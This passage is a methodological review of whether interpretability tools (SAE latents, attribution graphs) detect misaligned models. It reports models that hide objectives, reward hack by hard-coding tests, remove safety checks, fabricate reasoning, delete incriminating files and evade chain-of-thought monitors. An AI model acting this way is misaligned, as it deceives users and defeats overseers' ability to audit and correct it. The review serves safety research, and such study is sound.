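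These discoveries count in favour of SAEs as a tool for inspecting data, because a person can read what a latent responds to. They also complicate the DeepMind comparison, because the team corrected the formatting before training the linear probe, so the probe benefited from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues also found the punctuation problem with an ordinary linear classifier, by running it on a large collection of text and looking at the highest-scoring parts, so the advantage of SAEs for inspecting data may be that they are more convenient.

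A latent can classify an example correctly when the dataset's label is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but whose activations often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent did considerably better than a linear classifier trained on the original labels. The two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences. The 25% figure is uncertain, because native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

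DeLeeuw and colleagues' one favourable result has a different problem with its reference standard. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. The SAE activations, analysed together without the response labels, formed visibly separate groups for responses that made the trade and responses that refused. They describe these groups as deceptive and compliant, but a model that openly makes an illegal trade has not deceived anyone, and they didn't record whether it hid what it had done. The latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions", which suggests that the groups reflected whether a trade took place.

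### Whether these comparisons are fair to SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the conclusions drawn from the DeepMind study. He expects that even an SAE that perfectly divided activations into understandable concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than linear probes. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is a question about classification rather than SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede about their own work that even a model's true features might give a classifier only a slight advantage.

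A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that if linear probes work and SAEs don't, this counts against SAEs. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. He also said the experiment was only one of several reasons he changed his mind.

The reply is the stronger argument for a developer who wants a detector, because a detector that misses harmful requests is inadequate whatever the cause. The cause does matter when deciding how to improve SAEs. Marks's objection does succeed against the broader conclusion that an SAE must have decomposed the activations badly if its latents make poor classifiers.

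Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the model's concept might differ slightly from the one in the test. An SAE could correctly find the model's version of harmful intent and still score worse than a probe trained on the researchers' version. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of whether the latent reflects something the model uses. It would also be more useful to a developer concerned about deception, who needs to know what the model will do.

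Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where nobody has data that isolate the thing they want to detect. For example, when users are right, a model that outputs what they believe may give the same answers as a model that outputs what it represents as true. If researchers can't collect enough cases where the two differ, they can't train a probe to distinguish them, but a person might still recognise the relevant latents from what activates them. Marks and his colleagues had used a similar approach on a classifier that predicted people's professions partly from their gender. They removed the latents that seemed to be about gender, without needing gender labels. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

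Another participant doubted that such a lack of data would often arise if researchers put as much effort into collecting examples as into interpretability. Deception may be one of the harder cases, since Smith and Chughtai found it difficult to obtain confidently labelled examples. But without labelled lies, a developer can't measure a latent's sensitivity either. At best, there might be enough trustworthy examples to test a latent but too few to train a probe.

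Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments with very little data don't rule out an advantage for SAEs there, because their SAE classifiers also had to choose latents from the few examples available. The closest evidence is the AUROC of 0.695 for latents that Wu and colleagues chose by label alone, and a person who examined each latent carefully might do better. Developers can also create known cases by training a model to misbehave, and then look for latents by comparing the model before and after that training.

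## What features and graphs have shown about misaligned models

The evidence for these tools looks better in studies of models already known to be misaligned, meaning that they tend to act against what their developers or users intend. However, these studies establish different things. An association means that a latent is more active in misaligned models than in others. A prediction means that a latent chosen in advance identifies new cases. A causal effect means that changing the latent changes the behaviour more than a control edit does. Help to an auditor, which developers need most but which has the least support, means that investigators with the tool find problems that investigators without it miss.

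### Persona features

When researchers fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contain security holes, the model also starts giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied this effect, called emergent misalignment, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also produced it with wrong advice in eight other fields. When they asked a version trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

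The researchers measured misalignment by having a language model grade answers to 44 prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They also read samples of the worst answers to check the grader.

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer and followed four steps:

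1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and calculated each latent's change, Δⱼ = (average zⱼ after fine-tuning) − (average zⱼ before).
2. They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents, and kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
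4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction, and read the passages on which each latent was most active.

The latent with the strongest effect was tenth in the ranking. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent because it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that use role-play. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers and who also misbehave in other ways.

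This is good evidence of a causal effect, because steering worked in both directions and in several models. Subtracting the latent is more informative than adding it, since adding a latent for villains' speech might make any model sound like a villain. The size of the effects is less certain, because the researchers selected the 10 latents with the largest effects out of 1,000. The toxic persona latent explains only part of the misalignment. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, and no single latent reproduced the mix of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model.

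A simpler method can find a direction with similar effects. Soligo and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, took the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Steering with this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models more aligned. This behaviour can therefore be controlled without an SAE. The SAE's main contribution was the idea that fine-tuning had strengthened a type of character, which researchers would not have inferred from the direction alone. Wang and colleagues also say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler approaches.

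The change in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had used nine of those misaligned models, on the same prompts, to choose the latent. They did not use the models trained on subtly wrong advice when ranking latents, so those models are closer to new cases, but their training data came from the same fields and process.

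*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a related comparison, designed to cancel out changes caused only by the subject of the training data. This control is useful because training on medical advice would raise medical latents whether the advice was good or bad. The researchers then choose by hand from the 200 latents that rose most in each field, favouring those with labels about jailbreaks, deception and mockery. A set chosen this way will look relevant to misalignment even if latents with less striking labels matter just as much.

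### Whether the latent moved before the behaviour

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. With 5% bad answers, the toxic persona latent's activation had already risen substantially, while the misalignment score was still zero. They propose using such latents as an early warning of misalignment.

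The latent moved "early" only in the sense that it took less bad data to move it than to produce bad behaviour. Each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment does not show that the latent rises before bad behaviour appears within a single training run.

The comparison also favours the latent, because its average activation can rise by any small amount, while an answer counts as misaligned only if its grade passes a threshold. If grades ran from 0 to 100 with a threshold of 50, every answer could get 20 points worse and the misalignment score might still be zero. A fairer test would compare the latent with the average grade, or with the probability the model assigns to a known bad answer.

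Under the study's reference standard, a model with a raised latent but no misaligned answers is a false positive. The raised latent counts as an early warning only if more of the same training would have made the model misaligned. To use the latent as an alarm, a developer would need to know how often it also rises after harmless fine-tuning, including on material with many toxic characters, such as crime novels.

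An experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, comes closest to a prediction. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers that cheated on coding tests, for example by writing the expected results into the code. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation. But it was more likely than a model trained on honest solutions to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that interfered with its task. Its toxic persona latent was also more active. So a latent chosen for one problem also responded to another that the main evaluation missed. Wang and colleagues rightly call this result suggestive, because it comes from one kind of training applied to one model.

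In steering experiments, raising the toxic persona latent made the model remove safety checks more often but did not increase its false answers about tools. Raising a different latent, which is active on conversations where one character lies to another, increased both. This latent's examples are about the topic of deception, yet raising it made the model itself more deceptive, which suggests that the topic and the behaviour share some of the same representation. The latent could still respond to the topic when the model is honest, so its activity alone doesn't show that the model is lying.

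### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Wang and colleagues misaligned their models on purpose. Anthropic has studied a safety-relevant property that arose in ordinary training: its models often recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the test results are weak evidence of how it will behave with users.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes experiments with 100 "honeypots". These are invented scenarios that give the model an apparently unobserved opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions, but over 80% of its responses included a remark that the situation might be a test.

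The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent this awareness:

- Four were SAE latents that had become more active on misalignment tests during training. Their labels were "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety".
- Six were other SAE latents, found by less systematic methods, such as checking what was active when the model mentioned a test. One had the label "Living in a simulation or dream".
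- Four came from pairs of prompts instead of an SAE. For example, the researchers subtracted the activation after "The following is a real scenario" from the activation after "The following is a fictional scenario".

They then steered Sonnet 4.5 away from each of the 14 directions, one at a time. As controls, they steered it away from ten random SAE latents, at the same strength as the chosen latents. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For the most effective directions, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 0% to 8–9%. For most, the rate was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. Suppressing the random latents reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions.

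The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates the effect of that direction. Even without that bias, 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without any steering.

The random-latent control shows that not just any intervention of this strength causes misbehaviour. But random latents may have nothing to do with the scenario, whereas suppressing "Fake or suspicious content" could make the model worse at noticing anything suspicious, including a request to destroy evidence. A stricter control would use latents that are just as active on the honeypots but represent something irrelevant, such as office email.

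Anthropic discusses two similar explanations. A direction might combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, or steering might have damaged the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even when the unsteered model misbehaves. The researchers had also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get large effects without garbled answers.

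The effect varied between evaluations. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression produced at most a few misaligned actions. In an evaluation about financial crime, it produced none. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression and misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 in some conditions. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested explains part of the improvement during training, but the model had also improved in other ways.

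The researchers then checked whether four of the latents predicted behaviour without steering. They used the earlier version, because the final one mentioned tests too consistently, and collected ten responses to each honeypot. The latents were modestly good at identifying responses that mentioned a test. They only weakly distinguished misaligned from aligned responses among those that didn't mention one. The latents did even worse when the researchers used only activations from the prompt.

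The experiments provide fairly good evidence that these directions have a causal effect, but poor evidence that they have predictive value. This is almost the reverse of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), where premature heartbeats predicted death but suppressing them did not save lives. A developer could use the directions to estimate how much a model's good results depend on it treating the situation as a possible test, but not to identify which responses would be misaligned.

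### A graph of a hidden objective

Attribution graphs can suggest how a property of the model influences a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study a model organism built by Marks and colleagues. This model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training.

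Marks and colleagues gave documents to the model about a fictional study that listed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model began to exploit other biases on the list that it had not been trained to exploit, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. This suggests it had learned a general objective and not just the specific behaviours it was trained on.

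Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on this model. One latent represented the biases in the fictional study, and in ordinary text it was active almost exclusively on passages about those biases. But when 100 short questions and statements were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, the latent was active on all of them. Without that format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem.

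The graphs connected this latent and several related ones to three biased answers. The researchers then suppressed the latents in the original model to test two of these connections:

| Behaviour | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 9-1-1 if they see a crime | 42% | 6% |
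| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

The third answer recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. In its graph, the strongest paths to "chocolate" didn't involve the bias latents, probably because the model had been trained directly on this bias and had learned to produce it automatically. Steering against the bias latents still changed the answer to "vegetables". The graph suggested two causes of the behaviour, which could not have been identified from the answer alone.

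For this model, the evidence of a causal effect is strong. But the main latent would not help identify which answers exploit a bias, because it is active in every conversation. It might distinguish this model from models without the objective. To test that, researchers would need to measure the latent in a model that had read the same documents but never learned to exploit the biases, because changing the prompt's format controls only for the prompt.

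The objective was also unusually easy to recognise, because the training documents described it and were part of the CLT's training data. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether their method could find subtler goals that no document describes.

### Graphs of misleading reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often read this text for signs of misbehaviour, so it matters whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

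Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model had to calculate the square root of 0.64, and its graph had the expected path through the square root of 64. The other two problems involved the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one, it claimed to use a calculator, though it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. In the other, the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph had a path from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to 0.8, which is 4 ÷ 5. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

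When the researchers suppressed the latents on this path, Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new number. In the square-root problem, Haiku always reached the correct answer, whatever the user suggested.

Changing the suggestion is the more convincing test, and anyone who can prompt the model can do it without a graph. The graph adds an explanation of how the suggestion affects the calculation. The calculator example is weaker because the graph may have missed a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the examples are artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result beforehand.

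### Why one graph is like a case report

A medical case report can show that something happens, such as a normal HbA1c result in a person with diabetes. A single case can also refute a general claim. Haiku's backward calculation refutes the claim that a chain of thought always reflects how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues likewise describe their examples as "existence proofs" and a biased sample.

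An attribution graph of one prompt, like a medical case report, doesn't show how common a problem is. It gives no sensitivity or specificity because it includes no groups of known cases and controls. It also explains only one step of one answer, while a disposition such as dishonesty is a tendency across many situations. Lindsey and colleagues do report a frequency across 100 conversations, but it measures how often a latent is active, not how often the model exploits a bias.

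Researchers could turn the Haiku example into a diagnostic study. They would vary the user's suggestion to identify 100 answers that depend on it and 100 that don't, then show the graphs to a reader who doesn't know which is which. If the graphs were informative for only a quarter of these answers, as Lindsey and colleagues estimated for their prompts overall, a reader who made no mistakes would still detect only about 25 of the 100 answers that depend on the suggestion. The specificity might be much better, but three examples are too few to estimate it.

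### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them its objective, and three teams found it. According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data.

The game shows that people can find a hidden objective without knowing it in advance, which neither the persona study nor the graphs could show. It is weak evidence that SAEs were the reason teams succeeded. Even in the best case for SAEs, where the three successful teams had them and the fourth didn't, this pattern would occur by chance one time in four if SAEs were useless. Teams also differ in skill and in the other methods they use.

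Some of those methods could have been enough. The training data described the reward-model biases in plain language, so a team could have found them by searching it. The study also introduced a technique that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal what the model has learned to hide as an assistant without access to its activations.

To isolate the effect of SAEs, researchers would need to assign tools at random to many teams. That would be expensive, and people who have learned the answer can't audit the same model again.

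### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by replacing the teams with an AI agent, which they can run as often as they like. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or passing off code with hard-coded test results as a real solution. They taught each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and combined each method with two ways of training the model not to confess the behaviour.

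The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit for any of the four types of training. Some tools lowered the success rate. Steering the models towards honesty reduced it to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them.

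SAEs did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs, up from 1 of 16 without them, because latents about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But with three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. This model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so it wasn't a fully independent test. A gain this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time on a single model, but SAEs were tested on 56 models, which made a chance gain on at least one of them more likely.

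The SAE tool sometimes found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. For a model that hard-coded test results, the tool returned latents about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hard-coded results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, which in medical terms is the gap between clinical validity and clinical utility. They found that agents may neglect a useful tool, be distracted by irrelevant output, or fail to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis.

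A more capable agent or a skilled person might have done better with the same latents. The tool was also at a disadvantage because it listed the most active latents at one layer on 50 general prompts and didn't compare the model with the original Llama, a kind of comparison that worked for Wang and colleagues. But the same agent gained more than 20 percentage points from the best tool. So SAEs, as supplied here, were little help to this agent. Sheshadri and colleagues say that turning such methods into useful tools takes a lot of further development.

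### Use in recent system cards

Anthropic uses both tools when it assesses new models. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features and attribution graphs among the company's "practical tools for investigating model behavior", along with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes another experiment on evaluation awareness from that card. Suppressing the relevant representations made the model modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, but had little effect on other evaluations. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model might be more willing to assist misuse in real life than in tests, because it would be less suspicious. Or asking whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would ask that in real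 life too. The steering result is compatible with both interpretations, but only the first would mean that Anthropic's tests underestimate the risk.

For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the layers. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of the methods, lists feature labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic makes a stronger claim in *Claude Fable 5*, the card for the successor. It says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

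If a claim like this rests on labelled latents, it needs a test that separates the topic of wrongdoing from the model's representation of its own action. Researchers could compare a case where the model deletes files without permission with one where the user asked it to delete them. A latent for guilt should be active only in the first case. If it is active in both, it may respond to deletion or to anything that resembles misconduct.

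In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. This is an association, and it may instead reflect the presence of text written by other models, which tests often contain. One of the four latents that rose during Sonnet 4.5's training was labelled "Machine-generated text". Such a latent could separate tests from real conversations even if the model had no representation of being tested. To rule this out, researchers could compare real conversations that contain machine-written text with tests written by people.

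*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that the evaluators are mostly from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Feature labels can have a similar problem. For Sonnet 4.5, an automated process produced most of the labels, and people corrected only some.

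OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a reason to have such tools, but not evidence that they work. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When told to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

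### From planted problems to unplanned ones

Most of the positive results come from models in which researchers had planted a problem, and there are good reasons to expect worse results on unplanned problems. Planted problems usually come from short, narrow fine-tuning, which leaves a concentrated change in the activations. Wang and colleagues expected the misaligned representations to be among the most obvious changes in their models. A long and varied training run would change far more latents, most of them for harmless reasons. If 100,000 latents became more active and the ten relevant ones increased by a typical amount, a researcher who examined the 1,000 largest increases would probably find none of the ten.

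Researchers may also have described the problem in the training text, as they did for the reward-model biases and for half of the AuditBench models. Such descriptions make it more likely that the dictionary has a suitable latent and that a person will recognise it. An unplanned objective would have no such descriptions, and it might not match any concept people have a name for.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success varied with how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the agent identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like a future model with a real problem, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

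Planted problems can also be harder to find than real ones, because researchers deliberately train the models to hide them. Wang and colleagues came across an unplanned problem in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. The model sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked about everyday difficulties. The researchers could discover this from its answers, without an SAE.

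SAEs helped researchers study evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, an unplanned property, so the tools are not limited to model organisms. But the model often said in its answers that it suspected a test, so the researchers already knew what to look for. A property that doesn't show up in the model's text would be a harder case.

Developers could test that case retrospectively, because they keep snapshots of a model from different stages of training. When a problem is discovered only after release, they could check the snapshots to see whether a latent they had chosen beforehand was already rising before anyone noticed the problem. They would also need to check the same latent in models that never developed the problem, to find out how often it would have raised a false alarm.

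## Whether a more faithful tool predicts behaviour better

Newer SAE designs do better on the usual analytical measures, reconstructing activations with less error for the same number of active latents. If clinical validity rose along with analytical validity, a developer could expect each new design to identify deceptive models better. Whether clinical validity does rise depends partly on the kind of errors the tool makes.

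### How measurement error limits prediction

Psychologists have a standard formula, the attenuation formula, for the effect of measurement error on a correlation. It uses reliability, which is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences in the thing measured. If a latent's reliability is 0.5, half of the variation in its value reflects the feature and the other half is error. The formula is

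observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the tool × reliability of the outcome measure)

The outcome measure might be people's ratings of how deceptive each answer is, and these ratings also contain errors. Suppose the feature and deception have a true correlation of 0.8, the latent has a reliability of 0.5 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.9. The observed correlation is then 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.54. Random errors lower the correlation because they make both measurements vary more without making them vary together.

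Under this formula, a more reliable tool never predicts worse, but the gain depends on the true correlation. Raising the latent's reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the observed correlation from 0.54 to 0.72. If the true correlation were only 0.1, the same improvement would increase it from 0.07 to 0.09.

Measurement error can also explain only part of a poor result. With the original reliabilities, a perfect true correlation would appear as 0.67. If the developer observes a correlation of 0.1, dividing by 0.67 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.15, so a better SAE would not help much.

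An SAE's reliability is hard to estimate because running it twice on the same activation repeats the same error. Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds is more informative, but it doesn't detect errors they share.

### Errors that make a tool look better

The formula assumes that the tool's errors are unrelated to the outcome. If they are related, an inaccurate measurement can look like a good predictor.

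Suppose half the variation in a latent's value comes from a real deception feature and half comes from the length of the answer, and the two are unrelated. In the developer's test data, the model's lies tend to be longer than its honest answers, so length has a correlation of 0.6 with lying, while the deception feature has a correlation of 0.3. If the developer knows exactly which answers are lies, the formula gives an expected correlation between the latent and lying of 0.3 × √0.5, or 0.21. The actual correlation is (0.3 + 0.6) × √0.5, or 0.64.

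The developer then uses the latent on short status reports, where lies aren't longer than honest answers. The correlation drops to 0.21, although neither the latent nor the feature has changed.

Removing the influence of length before the original test would have lowered the latent's correlation with lying from 0.64 to 0.30, so the fix would have looked like a mistake. A benchmark can therefore favour the worse tool if its data contain a shortcut, and only data without the shortcut would reveal this.

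### What SAEBench found

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether better reconstruction goes with better performance on other tasks. They compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents each, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They used eight metrics:

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well with the SAE inserted |
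| Automated interpretability | Whether a latent's label predicts when it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent fails on cases that other latents cover |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact and leave related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but not other knowledge |
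| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one category harms the classifier for that category only |

The SAEs that reconstructed best often weren't the best at other tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, with fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth out of seven. But at typical sparsity levels, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

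Larger dictionaries generally had better reconstruction and more accurate labels. But absorption got worse for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most types also got worse at SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split general concepts into too many specific latents.

Reconstruction still matters to some extent. ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction and also did worse than every other type on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient".

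Of the eight metrics in SAEBench, unlearning is the closest to a practical safety task, but Gemma-2-2B scored well enough for the measurement to be meaningful on only one of the available test sets. The other tasks cover topics such as spelling, professions and facts about cities. None of the metrics requires independently establishing whether a model is deceptive, so SAEBench tests a step between reconstruction and clinical validity.

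### Noise in the benchmark

Some of the mismatch may come from the metrics. Chanin advised researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, which account for two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs. On artificial data with known features, SCR at its usual setting scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When TPP switched off 50 or more latents, its scores fell as SAEs trained for longer.

Chanin also trained four very similar Matryoshka designs from three seeds each, to see whether the metrics could distinguish differences between the designs from random variation between seeds. Only 7 of the 34 versions of the metrics clearly could, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. Researchers can therefore measure reconstruction much more reliably than usefulness. If a usefulness metric had a reliability of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.8 with reconstruction would appear as 0.36, even if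 reconstruction were measured perfectly.

Sparse probing was among the more reliable metrics, but it can be too easy. When Chanin allowed 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified individual planted features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs differed quite a lot in quality, with the average similarity between their latents and the true features ranging from 0.56 to 0.79.

Noise and easy tests can hide a positive relationship, but random noise alone doesn't reverse one, so it doesn't explain why absorption consistently got worse as larger dictionaries improved reconstruction. That pattern is stronger evidence of a conflict than the rankings are, although Chanin didn't audit the absorption metric.

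### Other tests of the relationship

Reconstruction error and sparsity can't determine which SAE is better for a particular task, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves. A small example shows why. Suppose the original activations are (2, 0) and (0, 2):

- The first SAE reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 2).
- The second SAE reconstructs them as (2, 0) and (0, 1).

Both SAEs have a total squared error of 1 and use one latent for each activation. If the first number represents deception and the developer flags any value above 1.5, only the second SAE works. For a property represented by the second number, only the first SAE works.

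*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports a case where better reconstruction barely changed probe accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned an existing SAE for Pythia-160M to improve its reconstruction, then trained probes on all its latents. The probes averaged 93.71% accuracy on eight tasks, compared with 93.69% for the original SAE. The researchers ran this test to check that fine-tuning had done no harm, and the original score left limited room for improvement. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* also concludes that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks researchers care about.

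Better labels don't guarantee better control of the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's label score with its steering score. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with better labels was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The relationship disappeared when they used only latents with a large effect on the model's next-word predictions. Selecting latents this way improved steering by about 50% over the best earlier method, so choosing the right latents seems more useful than choosing the SAE with the best labels.

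A researcher may also understand each latent correctly and still mispredict their combined effect. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed combinations of the 16 most active latents on each prompt and measured the effect on behaviour such as subject–verb agreement. They tested how well the sum of the latents' individual effects predicted the effect of removing them together.

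Such a sum of separate effects fails if, for example, either of two latents is enough to produce the correct verb. The result is 0 with neither latent and 1 with one or both, so the second latent adds nothing once the first is present. The best sum explains only two-thirds of the variation across the four combinations.

In the real models, adding up the effects of individual latents predicted the effects of removing combinations of them very well, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and actual rankings. For steering with several latents on MMLU-Pro exam questions, the correlation was only 0.59, and it rose to 0.78 when the researchers included the effects of pairs. Across six matched SAEs, reconstruction error was a poor predictor of how well this method worked, though six are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

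Smith and colleagues still provide the best evidence that improving an SAE can help a safety team. Their improvement came from extra training on more relevant text, in this case chat data. It's less clear that reconstructing ordinary web text slightly better would help.

### Four combinations of validity

Analytical and clinical validity can each be high or low. The clearest examples for SAEs are:

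| | Identifies the property of interest | Does not identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Good measurement | No clear case for a safety-relevant property. OpenAI's toxic persona latent comes closest, but the researchers chose it using nine of the misaligned models that it separated from aligned ones. | In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, SAEs reproduced up to 92% of the variance in random networks' activations but were poor at identifying anatomy. |
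| Poor measurement | Only in appearance. Smith and colleagues found a latent that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, apparently by responding to question marks, which only the harmless set contained. | Korznikov and colleagues trained a partly frozen SAE that explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at identifying concepts. |

The persona latent might belong in the top left if it identified misaligned models that were not used to choose it, and if its reading held up in separately trained SAEs. The question-mark latent is a real example of an error that correlates with the outcome. It may have measured punctuation very accurately, but it measured harmful intent poorly and would have failed once harmless requests stopped being questions.

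The examples on the right involve anatomy and ordinary concepts, so they show that these combinations can occur but not how common they are among deception detectors.

### Trust outside the tested conditions

More faithful tools may be worth building even if they don't do better on current benchmarks. Developers can't test a model in every situation it will face, and a correlation found under one set of conditions may not hold under another. If they know how the model produces its answers, they may be able to predict what it will do in untested situations.

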